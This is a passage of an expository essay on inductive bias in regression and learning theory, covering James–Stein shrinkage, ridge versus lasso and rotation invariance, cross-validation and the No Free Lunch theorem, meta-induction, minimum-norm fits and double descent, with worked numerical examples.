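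The result also depends on adding up squared errors, so there is no guarantee for someone who cares only about Clemente or only about the largest error in the group. The strict No Free Lunch theorem fails under squared error, so a method that wins for every possible set of true values is less surprising than it would be for yes-or-no predictions.

James–Stein improves only slightly on the plain measurements unless its target is near the truth. If all truths within a distance of 100 from the target are equally likely, the average improvement is about 0.008, out of an error of 10. A wider range makes it smaller still. The large gains in the table's first two rows come from a target near the truth, and the gardener has to know something about crops to choose one.

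Perlman and Chaudhuri show that even the guarantee disappears if people choose the target after seeing the data. In their parable, the crew of a starship lost in three-dimensional space want to estimate the position of a space station from the ship's own position. Any target will do, so the officers propose their home planets, which happen to be scattered symmetrically around the ship. Moving the estimate towards a randomly chosen planet adds a random step, which raises the expected error. Perlman and Chaudhuri conclude that shrinking can help only as much as one's reliable prior knowledge allows, and that without such knowledge it is likely to make estimates less accurate. This is slightly too harsh, because shrinking towards a target chosen in advance without any knowledge doesn't increase the average total error, though it barely reduces it.

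The baseball example follows their rule even though its target was the players' own average, because the statistician decided beforehand to shrink towards equality and used the data only to set the players' common level. A version of the theorem covers this procedure, but it requires at least four means instead of three.

### Ridge or James–Stein in a regression

The same formula can be applied to least-squares coefficients, multiplying all of them by one factor. With three or more coefficients and known noise variance, the total error of the fitted values is then lower than that of least squares, whatever the true coefficients are. According to the textbook chapter, "There is no such guarantee for ridge regression". But a single factor does little to stabilize unstable coefficients. In the greenhouse example, the instability was almost entirely in the gap direction, and shrinking all the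 coefficients enough to fix it would also wipe out the well-measured effect of overall warmth.

In Hastie's simulation of a regression with 54 features and 100 cases, well-tuned ridge regression did much better than the James–Stein estimates. Another example used ten measurements on 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease had progressed a year later. For LDL cholesterol, least squares gave a coefficient of 477 with a standard error of 339, while ridge with λ = 0.1 gave −71 with a standard error of 52. For predictions, however, the lower variance and the added bias seemed nearly to cancel out, so ridge helped much more with stabilizing the coefficients than with forecasting.

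Statisticians have tried to keep the stability of ridge regression while guaranteeing that its expected error never exceeds that of least squares, whatever the true coefficients are. An estimator with this guarantee is called minimax here. One approach is to let the penalty vary with the data, as the factor in James–Stein does. Casella (1980), in *Minimax Ridge Regression Estimation*, derived the exact conditions under which a large class of such estimators is minimax. He also showed that an estimator forced to meet these conditions quite likely loses the stability that Hoerl and Kennard wanted. The two aims conflict because ridge gets its stability by shrinking hard in the directions that the data barely determine, and this causes large errors when the true effect in those directions is large.

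### Ridge against the lasso

The lasso is a rival of ridge regression that penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients instead of the sum of their squares. Robert Tibshirani gave it its name in 1996, and geophysicists had used the idea a decade earlier. Its effect is easiest to see for a single coefficient whose least-squares estimate is z. The quantity to minimise is

(z − b)² + λ|b|.

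For positive b the slope is −2(z − b) + λ, which is zero at b = z − λ/2. If z is smaller than λ/2, the slope is positive for every positive b, and the minimum is at b = 0. Negative estimates behave in the same way. The lasso therefore moves each estimate towards zero by λ/2, stopping if it reaches zero, which is called soft-thresholding. With a threshold of 2, an estimate of 5 becomes 3 and an estimate of 1.5 becomes 0. Ridge with λ = 1 halves both, to 2.5 and 0.75.

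Suppose there are 100 uncorrelated features, scaled so that each least-squares estimate has noise variance 1. The true coefficients could all equal 1, or one could equal 10 and the rest 0.

| Method | Total squared error if all coefficients are 1 | Total squared error if one is 10 and the rest are 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 100 | 100 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 50 | 50 |
| James–Stein, target 0 | 51 | 51 |
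| Soft-thresholding at 0.75 | 70 | 27 |
| Soft-thresholding at 2 | 91 | 6 |

When all the coefficients are 1, ridge has an error of 0.5 on each, half from variance and half from statistical bias. Soft-thresholding at 2 sets about 84 of the 100 to zero, and its total error is hardly lower than the 100 from estimating every coefficient as zero. The best threshold for these coefficients is about 0.75, and even then soft-thresholding does clearly worse than ridge.

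When one coefficient is 10, ridge shrinks it to about 5, which adds 25 to the squared error. Ridge also keeps a quarter of the noise variance on each of the other 99 coefficients. Soft-thresholding at 2 has a squared error of about 5 on the large coefficient and only 0.01 on each of the others.

The ridge errors are equal because the squared coefficients add up to 100 in both cases. In each case, the error as a function of λ is 100(1 + λ²)/(1 + λ)², which reaches its minimum of 50 at λ = 1. James–Stein nearly matches this minimum without requiring a choice of λ.

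The lasso penalty does separate the two truths, because the absolute values add up to 100 for the coefficients of 1 but only to 10 for the single coefficient of 10. Columbia University's *Machine learning lecture slides* (2020) describe the lasso as a different inductive bias and include a theorem on what it favours. If the absolute values in a coefficient vector add up to A, then keeping its k largest entries and setting the others to zero gives a vector within A/√k of the original. If A is 10, keeping the 100 largest entries gives a vector within 1 of the original, even if the model has a million features. A vector with a small sum of absolute values is therefore nearly sparse, meaning that a few entries account for almost all of it.

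Ridge corresponds to a normal prior on each coefficient. The lasso estimate is the most probable value under a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails. According to Hastie, ridge assumes that more variables belong in the model and shrinks them all, while the lasso assumes fewer and can shrink those it keeps less.

### Betting on sparsity

Tibshirani and his colleagues defend the lasso with the "bet on sparsity" principle. In a passage that Gelman (2013) quotes, Tibshirani argues that the lasso penalty can estimate the truth efficiently if it is sparse, but that no method can recover a dense truth, in which many coefficients matter, without a lot of data per coefficient. So one may as well use the method that works when success is possible.

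The table supports the first half of the argument better than the second. With one measurement per coefficient, no method can accurately estimate 100 separate effects of size 1, but ridge still halves the total error, while soft-thresholding at 2 barely reduces it. A wrong bet on sparsity therefore leaves much more error than ridge would.

Gelman objects that in social science no effect is exactly zero. He sees a continuous range of effect sizes, rather than a few large effects among many tiny ones, which a sparse model could approximate well. With enough data, he argues, every difference between groups would turn out to be real. On this view, recovering a list of the variables that matter is not a sensible goal, so failing at it is no loss. He still uses sparse models because they are quick to compute, easy to understand and often more stable. He accepts that chemistry may be different,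 since one can look for the key compounds that make up a substance.

One reader of his post disagreed, arguing that even if no effect is exactly zero, many are small enough to treat as zero. Another shared his doubts about the bet, having found in several text-prediction tasks that the ridge penalty often predicted new data better than the lasso penalty, though the lasso sometimes did better. Neither penalty is mathematically better in general, since each predicts better when the true effects suit it.

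### Why the lasso depends on the choice of axes

The two true coefficient vectors in the table, one with 100 ones and the other with a single 10, both have length 10, so rotating the axes of the feature space can turn one into the other. Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023) point out in *The Fragility of Sparsity* that any coefficient vector can be rotated so that only one entry is non-zero, or so that all entries are equal. Ridge penalises only the length of the vector, which a rotation does not change, whereas the lasso penalises the sum of absolute values, which a rotation can change.

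The greenhouse example shows this with two features. Least squares gave (2, 0) for the two thermometers, and the lasso with λ = 0.1 gives (1.95, 0), so it drops the second thermometer. Suppose the gardener uses the sum and the difference of the two readings, each divided by √2, which amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees. The lasso now drops the difference, and its coefficients converted back to the two thermometers are (0.98, 0.98). If a heater fails and the first reading is 1 above average while the second is 1 below, the lasso fitted to the original readings predicts growth 1.95 above average, and the lasso fitted to the sum and difference predicts average growth. Ridge gives the thermometers coefficients of (1.04, 0.86) with either pair of features.

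The lasso therefore assumes that only a few of the features somebody has chosen to write down matter. If growth depends on the temperature at one thermometer, the original features are the right ones for the lasso. If it depends on overall warmth, the sum and difference of the readings are better. There is often a natural choice of features. For example, a gene or a chemical compound is a real object, while a weighted mixture of 100 genes usually isn't.

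Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, proved a lower bound on the error of rotation invariant learners on sparse targets. A learner is rotation invariant if its predictions stay the same when one rotation is applied to all the training inputs and the new input. Ridge regression, least squares and James–Stein with a target of zero all qualify. If the inputs have no favoured direction, such a learner has the same expected error on a problem and on every rotated version of it. Its expected error on a sparse target therefore can't be lower than the lowest average error any learner can achieve over all rotations of that target, nearly all of which are dense.

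The argument resembles the proof of the No Free Lunch theorem, with an even average over rotations in place of an even average over all target functions. The average over rotations still leaves something to learn, because every version is linear. In their set-up, each of d input patterns occurs m times, the target is a single feature with coefficient 1, and σ² is the noise variance. The expected error of any rotation-invariant learner is then at least

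((d − 1)/d) × σ²/(σ² + m).

If d is 100 and m equals σ², this is 0.495. On the scale of the table, where the single coefficient is 10, it becomes 49.5, so ridge's error of 50 is almost the best that any rotation-invariant method can achieve. Soft-thresholding reaches an error of 6 because it is not rotation-invariant.

The bound also covers many neural networks. If a network's first layer connects every input to every unit, and its starting weights come from a distribution with no favoured direction, then training by gradient descent (repeated small steps that reduce the error) is rotation invariant. Warmuth and colleagues show that writing each weight as a product of two separately trained numbers removes the limit, because gradient descent then passes close to the sparse target before it starts to fit the noise. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*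 (2026) extends the lower bound to yes-or-no labels, where the excess error is at least on the order of (d − 1)/n for n examples.

Those results favour the lasso when the truth is sparse in the given features. Kolesár and colleagues estimate that, with 50 or more features, a random rotation of a sparse problem has less than a 10⁻²¹ chance of still being approximately sparse. Researchers do not rotate their features at random, but seemingly harmless choices about how to code them can also affect sparsity. Suppose the effect of age is a step at 40 in a study of people aged 20 to 59. Using one indicator for each year of age, with 20 as the baseline, gives 20 non-zero coefficients, while a single indicator for "40 or over" gives one.

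"The Fragility of Sparsity" re-analysed three published studies that relied on sparsity. One estimated the effect of abortion on violent crime in US states, with 294 control variables and 576 observations. The sparsity-based estimate ranged from −0.24 to 0.11, depending on where the controls were centred before they were squared and multiplied together. Least squares gave 0.006 in every case, because the choice of centre does not affect it. Ridge would have been affected too, because moving the centre of a variable before squaring it is not a rotation.

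Kolesár and colleagues recommend plain least squares unless the number of features is close to the number of observations. But in the crime study, least squares had a standard error of 0.755, nearly seven times that of the published estimate. The least-squares estimate was stable under every choice of features but too imprecise to show whether the effect was large, small or absent.

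## Choosing the preference from data

How well ridge regression or the lasso predicts depends on the true effects, which nobody knows in advance. People therefore usually try several values of λ and keep the one that best predicts data held out from the fitting. If that works, the data might supply the inductive bias, and nobody would have to assume one.

### Leave-one-out cross-validation

Suppose a second seedling measures 1, 2 and 2 centimetres at the end of weeks 1, 2 and 3, and the gardener again fits "height = b × week" with a ridge penalty. Cross-validation hides part of the data, fits the model to the rest and checks the prediction for the hidden part. The leave-one-out version hides one measurement at a time.

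With week 3 hidden, the other two measurements give a coefficient of (1×1 + 2×2)/(1 + 4 + λ) = 5/(5 + λ). Without a penalty, the prediction for week 3 is 3 centimetres, with a squared error of 1. With λ = 1, the prediction is 2.5 centimetres, with a squared error of 0.25. Hiding week 1 instead gives a coefficient of 10/(13 + λ), and hiding week 2 gives 7/(10 + λ).

| λ | Squared error, week 1 hidden | Week 2 hidden | Week 3 hidden | Total |
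|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.69 | 1.00 | 3.01 |

Cross-validation picks λ = 1. The gardener then refits to all three measurements, which gives a coefficient of 11/15, or 0.73, and a prediction of 2.9 centimetres for week 4. The choice of λ depends on the data. If the third height had been 3 centimetres, the total error for λ = 0 would have been zero, and cross-validation would have picked no penalty.

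The data influence only the part of the bias that the gardener left open. The gardener chose the four candidate values of λ (a finer list would have led to about 1.6), the pull towards zero and the feature. Cross-validation cannot distinguish between two features that are equal wherever there are measurements. Suppose the feature were z = w + (w − 1)(w − 2)(w − 3) instead of the week number w. The two features are equal in weeks 1, 2 and 3, so all twelve errors in the table stay the same and cross-validation again picks λ = 1. In week 4, however, z is 10, so the prediction is 7.3 centimetres instead of 2.9.

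Cross-validation can sometimes separate them. If every week has its own coefficient, the prediction for a hidden week is always zero, so the total is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 for every candidate λ. Cross-validation therefore can't choose a λ for that model, but it would correctly select the model with a shared slope.

### Anti-cross-validation

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert imagines two scientists with the same favourite learning algorithms. Scientist A chooses among them by cross-validation, while scientist B uses anti-cross-validation, which picks the algorithm with the largest cross-validation error. With the second seedling, B would pick λ = 10 and predict 1.8 centimetres for week 4.

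Once the list of candidates is fixed, each scientist's whole procedure is a learning algorithm, because it turns training data into predictions. By the No Free Lunch theorem, the two procedures therefore have the same average error under zero-one loss. In 1996, Wolpert gave this as one of the main illustrations of his theorem.

Scientist B can do better than scientist A on the eight kinds of oatmeal. The two candidate rules are to predict the majority verdict and to predict the minority verdict. Someone tries four kinds and likes three of them. When each verdict is hidden in turn and predicted from the other three, the majority rule gets three of the four right and the minority rule gets one. A therefore follows the majority rule and predicts that all four untried kinds are tasty, while B follows the minority rule and predicts that none are. If exactly four of the eight kinds are tasty, only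 one of the untried kinds is, so A is wrong about three and B about one. Averaged over all the ways to pick four kinds when half of the eight are tasty, A's error is 0.63 and B's is 0.37.

Wolpert used the same pair of rules in 2021 to show that cross-validation can fail where another method succeeds. If the truth is either "all tasty" or "none tasty", B is always wrong. By the theorem, B must then have an error below 1/2 under some other prior. Since A and B always make opposite predictions, their errors add up to 1, so A does worse than a coin toss under that prior. The half-and-half tables are one such prior.

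Using squared error does not make A the better choice. Suppose outputs are whole numbers from −2 to 2 and every target function is equally likely. A guess g for week 4 then has an expected squared error of g² + 2, whatever the first three weeks showed. A's guess of 2.93 has an expected error of 10.6 and B's guess of 1.83 has 5.4, because B's larger penalty keeps its guess closer to zero.

That comparison holds for one set of measurements, and with others cross-validation picks the larger penalty. If outputs can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible sets of three measurements, few enough to check them all. In 18 of them, cross-validation picks λ = 10 and anti-cross-validation picks no penalty. Even so, B's average error for week 4 is 1.06 and A's is 1.21. A chooses a light penalty when the measurements rise or fall together along a slope, which is when the fitted slope is steepest and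 the prediction is furthest from zero. When all functions are equally likely, such an alignment is a coincidence and gives no information about week 4. Always predicting 0 gives an average error of 0.67, lower than either scientist's.

Wolpert does not suggest hiring scientist B. He regards cross-validation as a formal version of the scientific method, in which researchers judge theories by experiments done after the theories were proposed. He finds it interesting that researchers argue about almost every other bias, such as a preference for smooth functions or for few parameters, but not about the preference for cross-validation, and that nobody has written down the prior over target functions that would justify it.

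Schaffer had noticed the bias in cross-validation before the theorem was well known. In *Selecting a Classification Method by Cross-Validation* (1993), he found that the technique can give better average results than any single method and reduces the risk of choosing a very bad one. But he called it "no more or less a form of bias" than simpler strategies, since it depends on prior knowledge in the same way. Zhu and Rohwer (1996), in *No Free Lunch for Cross-Validation*, used numerical examples to show that this limitation also matters in practice. Goutte (1997), in *Note on Free Lunches and Cross-Validation*, replied that a stricter use of cross-validation gives the expected results on simple examples. The two positions are compatible because good results on simple examples do not show that cross-validation works for all target functions.

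### A guarantee relative to the candidates

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the first step of the argument about the two scientists, which fixes the scientists' list of algorithms. They treat the list as an input from the user, like the model in other standard methods, and ask how well cross-validation does with whatever list it is given.

They answer it for a simple version. Split n examples in half, train all m candidates on the first half, and keep the one with the fewest errors on the second. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, then under zero-one loss

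expected error of the chosen candidate ≤ expected error of the best candidate + √(ln m / n).

The proof uses the earlier bound of √(ln N / 2n) for choosing from N fixed rules. After training on the first half of the data, the m candidates are fixed rules, and none of them was trained on the n/2 examples in the second half. Replacing N with m and n with n/2 gives the result.

With a million candidates and 10,000 examples, the extra error is at most 0.037. The guarantee can also help a method that has no built-in safeguard against overfitting. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new case the majority label of the k most similar training cases. With k = 1 it fits the training data perfectly and often overfits badly. There are at most n sensible values of k, so with 1,000 examples the extra error compared with the best k is at most 0.083.

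By the same calculation, the expected error of anti-cross-validation approaches that of the worst candidate.

The guarantee is compatible with Wolpert's theorem, which gives both scientists the same average. Under an even average over target functions, the best and worst candidates on any reasonably short list both have errors very close to 1/2. Cross-validation approaches the best candidate's error and anti-cross-validation the worst's, so their errors are almost equal. With plenty of data, scientist B can therefore beat both A and a coin toss only if the whole list is nearly useless, and only by a tiny margin. The half-and-half oatmeal table allowed a large margin because it had eight inputs and four examples. The guarantee also counts inputs that the learner has already seen, but that makes very little difference when there are many inputs. With 40 yes-or-no attributes, all combinations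 equally likely, and a million examples, counting the seen inputs changes the error by less than one in a million on average.

The guarantee has limits, several of which Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out themselves:

- The number of candidates must not grow exponentially with the data. Choosing which of 1,000 features to include means choosing among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, and with 1,000 examples the extra error could then be as large as 0.83.
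- The bound covers zero-one loss and a fixed number of splits. The mathematics of the leave-one-out version is harder and still a research topic, and under squared error the value of cross-validation depends partly on the user's goal.
- The candidates it compares have trained on only half the data.
- The examples must be independent draws from one distribution.

The seedling example meets almost none of these conditions. It has three measurements, it uses squared error, and week 4 is not a random draw from the same source as weeks 1 to 3.

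A reviewer of their paper raised a subtler objection. Any method that trusts past accuracy assumes that the evidence so far is not misleading, whatever list it receives, and that looks like an inductive bias in the method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that one can call it a bias, but they place it in the statement of the problem. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, it is provably right to trust them rather than distrust them. The reply is sound, but it depends on the claim that future cases will come from the same distribution as past ones. That claim is also inductive, and cross-validation cannot check it, because the held-back examples come from the past too.

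### Learning from earlier problems

A good list of candidates can come from experience with similar problems. For example, a gardener who has fitted growth curves to hundreds of plants knows roughly which slopes and penalties work. Researchers call the automatic version of this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* contains a short proof that the No Free Lunch theorem also applies to choosing a preference from data. Suppose there are N prediction problems, each with a target function that assigns one of k labels to each of n inputs. There are kⁿ such functions, so we can number them from 0 to kⁿ − 1. A sequence of problems is then a single function from each problem's position to the number of its target function. Learning what the next problem will be like means predicting this function's value at an unseen input, which the basic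 theorem already covers.

We can treat each person's taste in oatmeal as one problem with 256 possible answers. Suppose five people will taste all eight kinds, and we know the complete verdicts of the first three. The other two could have any tastes, so there are 256² = 65,536 possible continuations, and each possible taste for the fourth person occurs in exactly 256 of them. This is true even if the first three people agreed about every kind. Knowing all the answers to earlier problems therefore doesn't favour any answer to the next one, unless some sequences of problems are more likely than others to begin with.

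The same paper uses a toy model to test whether evolution could have given humans their bias. In an infinite population, each creature is born with a fixed function that maps every whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Each day one number comes up, and only the creatures whose function returns it unchanged survive. The first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11, so after three days all survivors answer correctly on those three. On day four a number comes up that has not appeared before. If the original population contained all functions in equal proportions, the survivors' answers to this number are spread evenly over all 19 possibilities, and one in 19 survives, the same fraction as on day one.

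Selection here follows the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule. The original population is the prior, the daily test is the data, and the survivors are the posterior. A slightly uneven original population leads to a very different outcome. Suppose one creature in a million is born with a rule that copies every number, and the rest are an even mixture. After tests on six different numbers, the copiers make up 98 per cent of the survivors, and about 98 per cent of the population survives day seven. Selection can amplify a bias enormously, but the copiers had to be over-represented before the first test. Real life presumably did not begin with an even mixture, since simple chemical machinery computes some functions far more readily than others. The paper bases its proposal on that observation.

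Earlier growth curves still help the gardener if plants resemble one another, and it is reasonable to believe that they do. But that belief is a prior over problems, and the gardener cannot get it from more growth curves, for the same reason that more bowls could not provide a prior over verdicts.

### Following the methods that have done best

Gerhard Schurz argues that experience can guide the choice of method without any such prior. He starts from Hume's circularity argument, which Wesley Salmon illustrated in 1957 with counter-induction, the method of predicting the opposite of past patterns. Counter-induction has failed so far, so by its own rule it will succeed from now on. Scientist B could defend anti-cross-validation with the same reasoning.

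Schurz (2023), in *In Search for Optimal Methods*, tries to show only that a certain strategy does as well as any available alternative. He gives up the aim of showing that induction is reliable, because in some possible worlds no method is. Hans Reichenbach had tried to show the same for ordinary induction, but nobody can rule out in advance that a clairvoyant would predict better. Schurz therefore applies induction to the prediction methods themselves. A meta-inductivist bases predictions on the track records of all the methods whose predictions one can see, and so will follow a clairvoyant if one turns up and succeeds.

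The simplest version copies whichever method has done best so far, and it can do much worse than the methods it copies. Suppose one method always predicts "tasty", the other always predicts "not tasty", and the copier follows the first when they are tied. On day one the copier predicts "tasty", and the bowl is bad. The second method now leads, so on day two the copier predicts "not tasty", and the bowl is good. The methods are tied again. If the bowls keep alternating, the copier is wrong every day, while each method is right half the time.

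Schurz's preferred version predicts a weighted average of the methods' predictions. After n rounds with m methods, each method's weight is exp(ηS), where S is its total score minus the meta-inductivist's and η = √(8 ln m/(n + 1)). A method loses influence quickly once it falls behind. For the alternating bowls, the weights stay nearly equal and the prediction settles close to one half. After 1,000 days the average absolute error is about 0.52, compared with 0.5 for each of the two methods and 1 for the copier.

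A theorem from machine learning covers all cases, provided that the loss function is convex, which means that averaging two predictions never costs more than the average of their losses. The success rate is 1 minus the average loss. For every possible sequence of events,

success rate of the best method − success rate of the weighted average ≤ 1.77 √(ln m / n).

With ten methods, the gap is at most 0.085 after 1,000 rounds and 0.0085 after 100,000. Unlike the guarantee for cross-validation, this one does not require the events to be independent draws, and it holds even for chaotic sequences and sequences that an opponent designs to mislead.

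Schurz then argues in two steps. First, there are purely mathematical grounds for using meta-induction on top of whatever methods one has. Second, inductive methods have so far predicted better than observable non-inductive ones, so by meta-induction we should continue using them. He maintains that the second step can appeal to past success without circularity because the first has already justified relying on track records.

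### Wolpert's objection and Schurz's answer

Wolpert accepts the theorem about meta-induction but denies that it solves Hume's problem. The theorem compares methods head-to-head on the same sequence, and he had already shown that such comparisons can favour one method. In his 1995 working paper, he noted that cross-validation may have such an advantage over anti-cross-validation, even under zero-one loss. But the No Free Lunch theorem concerns each method's average error on its own, which for yes-or-no events is 1/2 for every method, including meta-induction. Under conventional Bayesian decision theory, people should minimise expected error, so in his view a head-to-head advantage gives them no reason to prefer a method.

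His second argument is that for any method there is a prior under which its opposite beats a coin toss and the method itself does not, as with the two scientists and the half-and-half tables. He therefore rejects the claim that meta-induction must succeed if any method does. He adds that the guarantee is weaker in practice because scientists consider only a few theories at a time and rarely revise their choice. Rare revision does weaken it, but having fewer theories tightens the bound, since m is smaller.

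Schurz agrees that such priors exist but answers that the theorem doesn't apply to Wolpert's example. It guarantees success only relative to methods whose predictions the meta-inductivist can see, and in the example the opposite method's predictions are hidden. If those predictions become visible, the method joins the pool, and meta-induction will approach its success wherever it is best. This is a fair reading of the theorem, but it also shows how modest the guarantee is. The enlarged pool leads to a new meta-inductive method, which has its own opposite outside the pool.

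He also explains why meta-induction's advantage doesn't show up in the average. Under the even average, almost every infinite sequence of yes-or-no events looks like a series of coin tosses, on which no method does better than chance in the long run. The sequences on which meta-induction clearly beats an inferior method have a total probability of zero, but there are uncountably many of them, and they include every sequence on which intelligent prediction has a chance. Meta-induction lags slightly behind the best method in the short run, but he defends it as a compromise that does well in regular environments and avoids heavy losses in irregular ones.

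In part of the exchange, Wolpert misunderstood Schurz as recommending a prior that spreads probability evenly over frequencies, as Laplace's rule does, and objected that statistical physics relies on even probabilities over patterns. Schurz replied that he recommends no particular prior, and that a physicist's distribution describes the world, whereas an epistemologist's prior describes a degree of belief.

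Schurz argues that Wolpert's average over all priors still relies on a uniform prior, now over the priors themselves. If an event has probability p, and every p from 0 to 1 counts equally, its average probability is the integral of p from 0 to 1, which is 1/2. A uniform prior on whether the event happens gives the same probability.

His conclusion is correct, but the calculation covers only a single event. If one unknown p applied to all eight kinds of oatmeal, averaging over p would give Laplace's rule, and six bad bowls would then be evidence about the seventh. The argument requires an average over every prior, meaning every way of dividing probability among the 256 target functions. If that average treats the functions alike, each gets a probability of 1/256. A learner's expected error is a weighted sum, with the functions' probabilities as weights, so averaging it over all priors in this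 way gives the same number as calculating it once with the uniform prior. But Wolpert's opposites do not depend on the average, because scientist A loses on the half-and-half tables whatever weight they get.

For a person who has no prior they trust, a small gap to the best available method on every possible sequence is worth having. Wolpert's appeal to expected error doesn't apply to them, because they have nothing to calculate it with. But the quality of the pool still matters as much as the list of candidates did for cross-validation. Schurz stresses that meta-induction cannot succeed without competent methods to follow. Suppose the gardener's pool holds a hundred ridge learners, each with a separate coefficient for every week and a different value of λ. They all predict a height of zero for every new week, so their weighted average does too, and it matches the best method in the pool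 exactly.

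## Fitting the data perfectly without a penalty

The gardener could also drop the penalty and fit the measurements as closely as possible. If the model has more coefficients than there are measurements, many sets of coefficients fit exactly, and the choice among them has to depend on something other than the data.

Take a linear model with two coefficients and no constant, and a single observation with input (1, 2) and output 5. The coefficients (1, 2) fit it exactly, since 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, and so do (5, 0) and (−1, 3). At the new input (2, 1), these three fits predict 4, 10 and 1. Every exact fit has the form (1, 2) + t(2, −1) for some number t, because (2, −1) contributes nothing at the input (1, 2). The prediction at the new input is 4 + 3t, which can be any number.

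The sum of squared coefficients is 5 + 5t², which is smallest at t = 0. So (1, 2) is the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the shortest coefficient vector (the norm is the vector's length). The ridge solution is 5/(5 + λ) × (1, 2), which is (0.83, 1.67) for λ = 1 and approaches (1, 2) as λ shrinks to zero. Along (2, −1) the data have an eigenvalue of 0, so the ridge factor s/(s + λ) is zero for every positive λ. Columbia University's lecture notes describe choosing the minimum-norm solution as a tie-breaking rule and point out that the data give no reason to prefer short coefficient vectors to long ones.

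### Where gradient descent stops

Many programs fit models by gradient descent, which produces the preference without any penalty. The current error is e = 5 − b₁ − 2b₂. The gradient of e² is −2e × (1, 2), so every step adds a multiple of (1, 2) to the coefficients. Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.05, the first step adds 0.05 × 2 × 5 × (1, 2) = (0.5, 1), which halves the error. The next two steps reach (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75), and the coefficients converge to (1, 2).

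If gradient descent starts at (2, 0) instead, the steps go through (2.3, 0.6) and (2.45, 0.9) to (2.6, 1.2), which also fits exactly but predicts 6.4 at the new input. The starting point equals 0.4 × (1, 2) + 0.8 × (2, −1). Training raises the 0.4 to 1 and leaves the 0.8 unchanged, because no step moves along (2, −1). Gradient descent therefore ends at the exact fit nearest to its start. Ridge regression would give the same answer with a vanishing penalty that pulls towards (2, 0) instead of zero. The starting point is part of the inductive bias, even if the programmer chose it for convenience.

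Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) that the argument holds for any number of observations. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs, so coefficients b that start at zero always have the form Xᵀα for some list of numbers α. An exact fit also requires Xb = y, so XXᵀα = y. If no training input is a linear combination of the others, this equation has one solution α, and b = Xᵀα is the exact fit with the smallest norm.

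### Random labels

Neural networks often have far more adjustable weights than training examples, so training them also involves choosing between exact fits. To test how much such networks can fit, Zhang and colleagues replaced every label in the CIFAR10 training set, which has 50,000 photographs in ten classes, with a random one. They then trained standard networks without changing the settings. A network with about 1.6 million weights learned all 50,000 random labels, but it classified only 9.78 per cent of test photographs correctly, about the rate expected by chance.

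With the true labels, the same network also fitted the training data perfectly, but it classified 85.75 per cent of the test photographs correctly with no explicit measure against overfitting. Adding weight decay, the ridge penalty applied to a network's weights, raised this to 86.03 per cent. Training on randomly cropped copies of the photographs helped more, giving 89.31 per cent. On ImageNet, with over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95 per cent of random labels.

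The architecture and training algorithm were the same in both cases, so limited capacity can't explain the success on true labels. The penalty can't explain much of it either. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every training label, and their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. So the networks' inductive bias, whatever it is, suits the real labels of photographs but is too weak to prevent the networks from fitting random ones.

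### Double descent

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) showed that test error can fall again as a model grows past the point where it fits its training data perfectly. Textbooks used to warn that a model with zero training error will usually predict badly, because test error falls as a model gets more flexible, then rises as it starts to fit noise. Belkin and colleagues trained models with growing numbers of random features on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, taking the minimum-norm solution whenever several fitted exactly. Error fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model could only just fit the data and was useless for classification. With more features, error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. They called this "double descent" and also found it in small neural networks and random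 forests (averages of many decision trees).

The peak itself was not new. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* traces it to work by Opper and others in 1989, and a version of it appears in Grosse's simulation with 100 features, where the number of training cases varies instead of the number of features. The errors are simple enough to calculate. Suppose the features are independent with variance 1, the noise has variance 1, and the true squared coefficients add up to 10. With n training cases, the average squared error of the minimum-norm solution, beyond the unavoidable noise, is

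10(1 − n/100) + n/(99 − n) for n below 99, and

100/(n − 101) for n above 101, where it is ordinary least squares.

| Training cases | Error without a penalty | Error of ridge with λ = 10 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| 90 | 11.0 | 3.2 |
| 98 | 98.2 | 2.8 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 2.3 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Predicting zero for everything would give an error of 10. With 98 cases, the unpenalised learner's error is nearly ten times that and much higher than it was with 50 cases, while ridge regression's error has no such peak.

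The second term in the first formula is the error caused by noise. A single observation shows why this term becomes very large near 100 cases but not far from it. Suppose the observation's output is pure noise of variance 1. The shortest coefficient vector that fits it has an average squared length of 1/S, where S is the sum of the squared inputs. With one feature, S is often close to zero and the average of 1/S is infinite. With ten features the average is 1/8, as in the James–Stein calculation, and with 100 it is 1/98. Extra features allow a model to fit the same noise with smaller coefficients. Belkin and colleagues saw this in a curve fitted through ten points. The coefficient vector had a length of about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000, and the curve looked smoother with 4,000.

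Extra features also dilute the signal. If 100 features matter equally, one observation recovers on average only 1 per cent of the signal, which is why the first term in the formula stays close to 10 when cases are few. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats double descent as mainly a matter of variance and warns that it doesn't mean larger models always generalise better. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), the mathematics is solid for linear regression, random features and kernel methods, but a complete theory is still missing.

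### When fitting noise does little harm

A perfect fit is harmless when the model has somewhere to put the noise that new cases rarely touch. The second seedling, with heights of 1, 2 and 2 centimetres, is a small example. Suppose the gardener again combines the week number with a separate on-off feature for each week. If the slope is b, an exact fit needs weekly coefficients of 1 − b, 2 − 2b and 2 − 3b. The minimum-norm solution minimises

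b² + (1 − b)² + (2 − 2b)² + (2 − 3b)².

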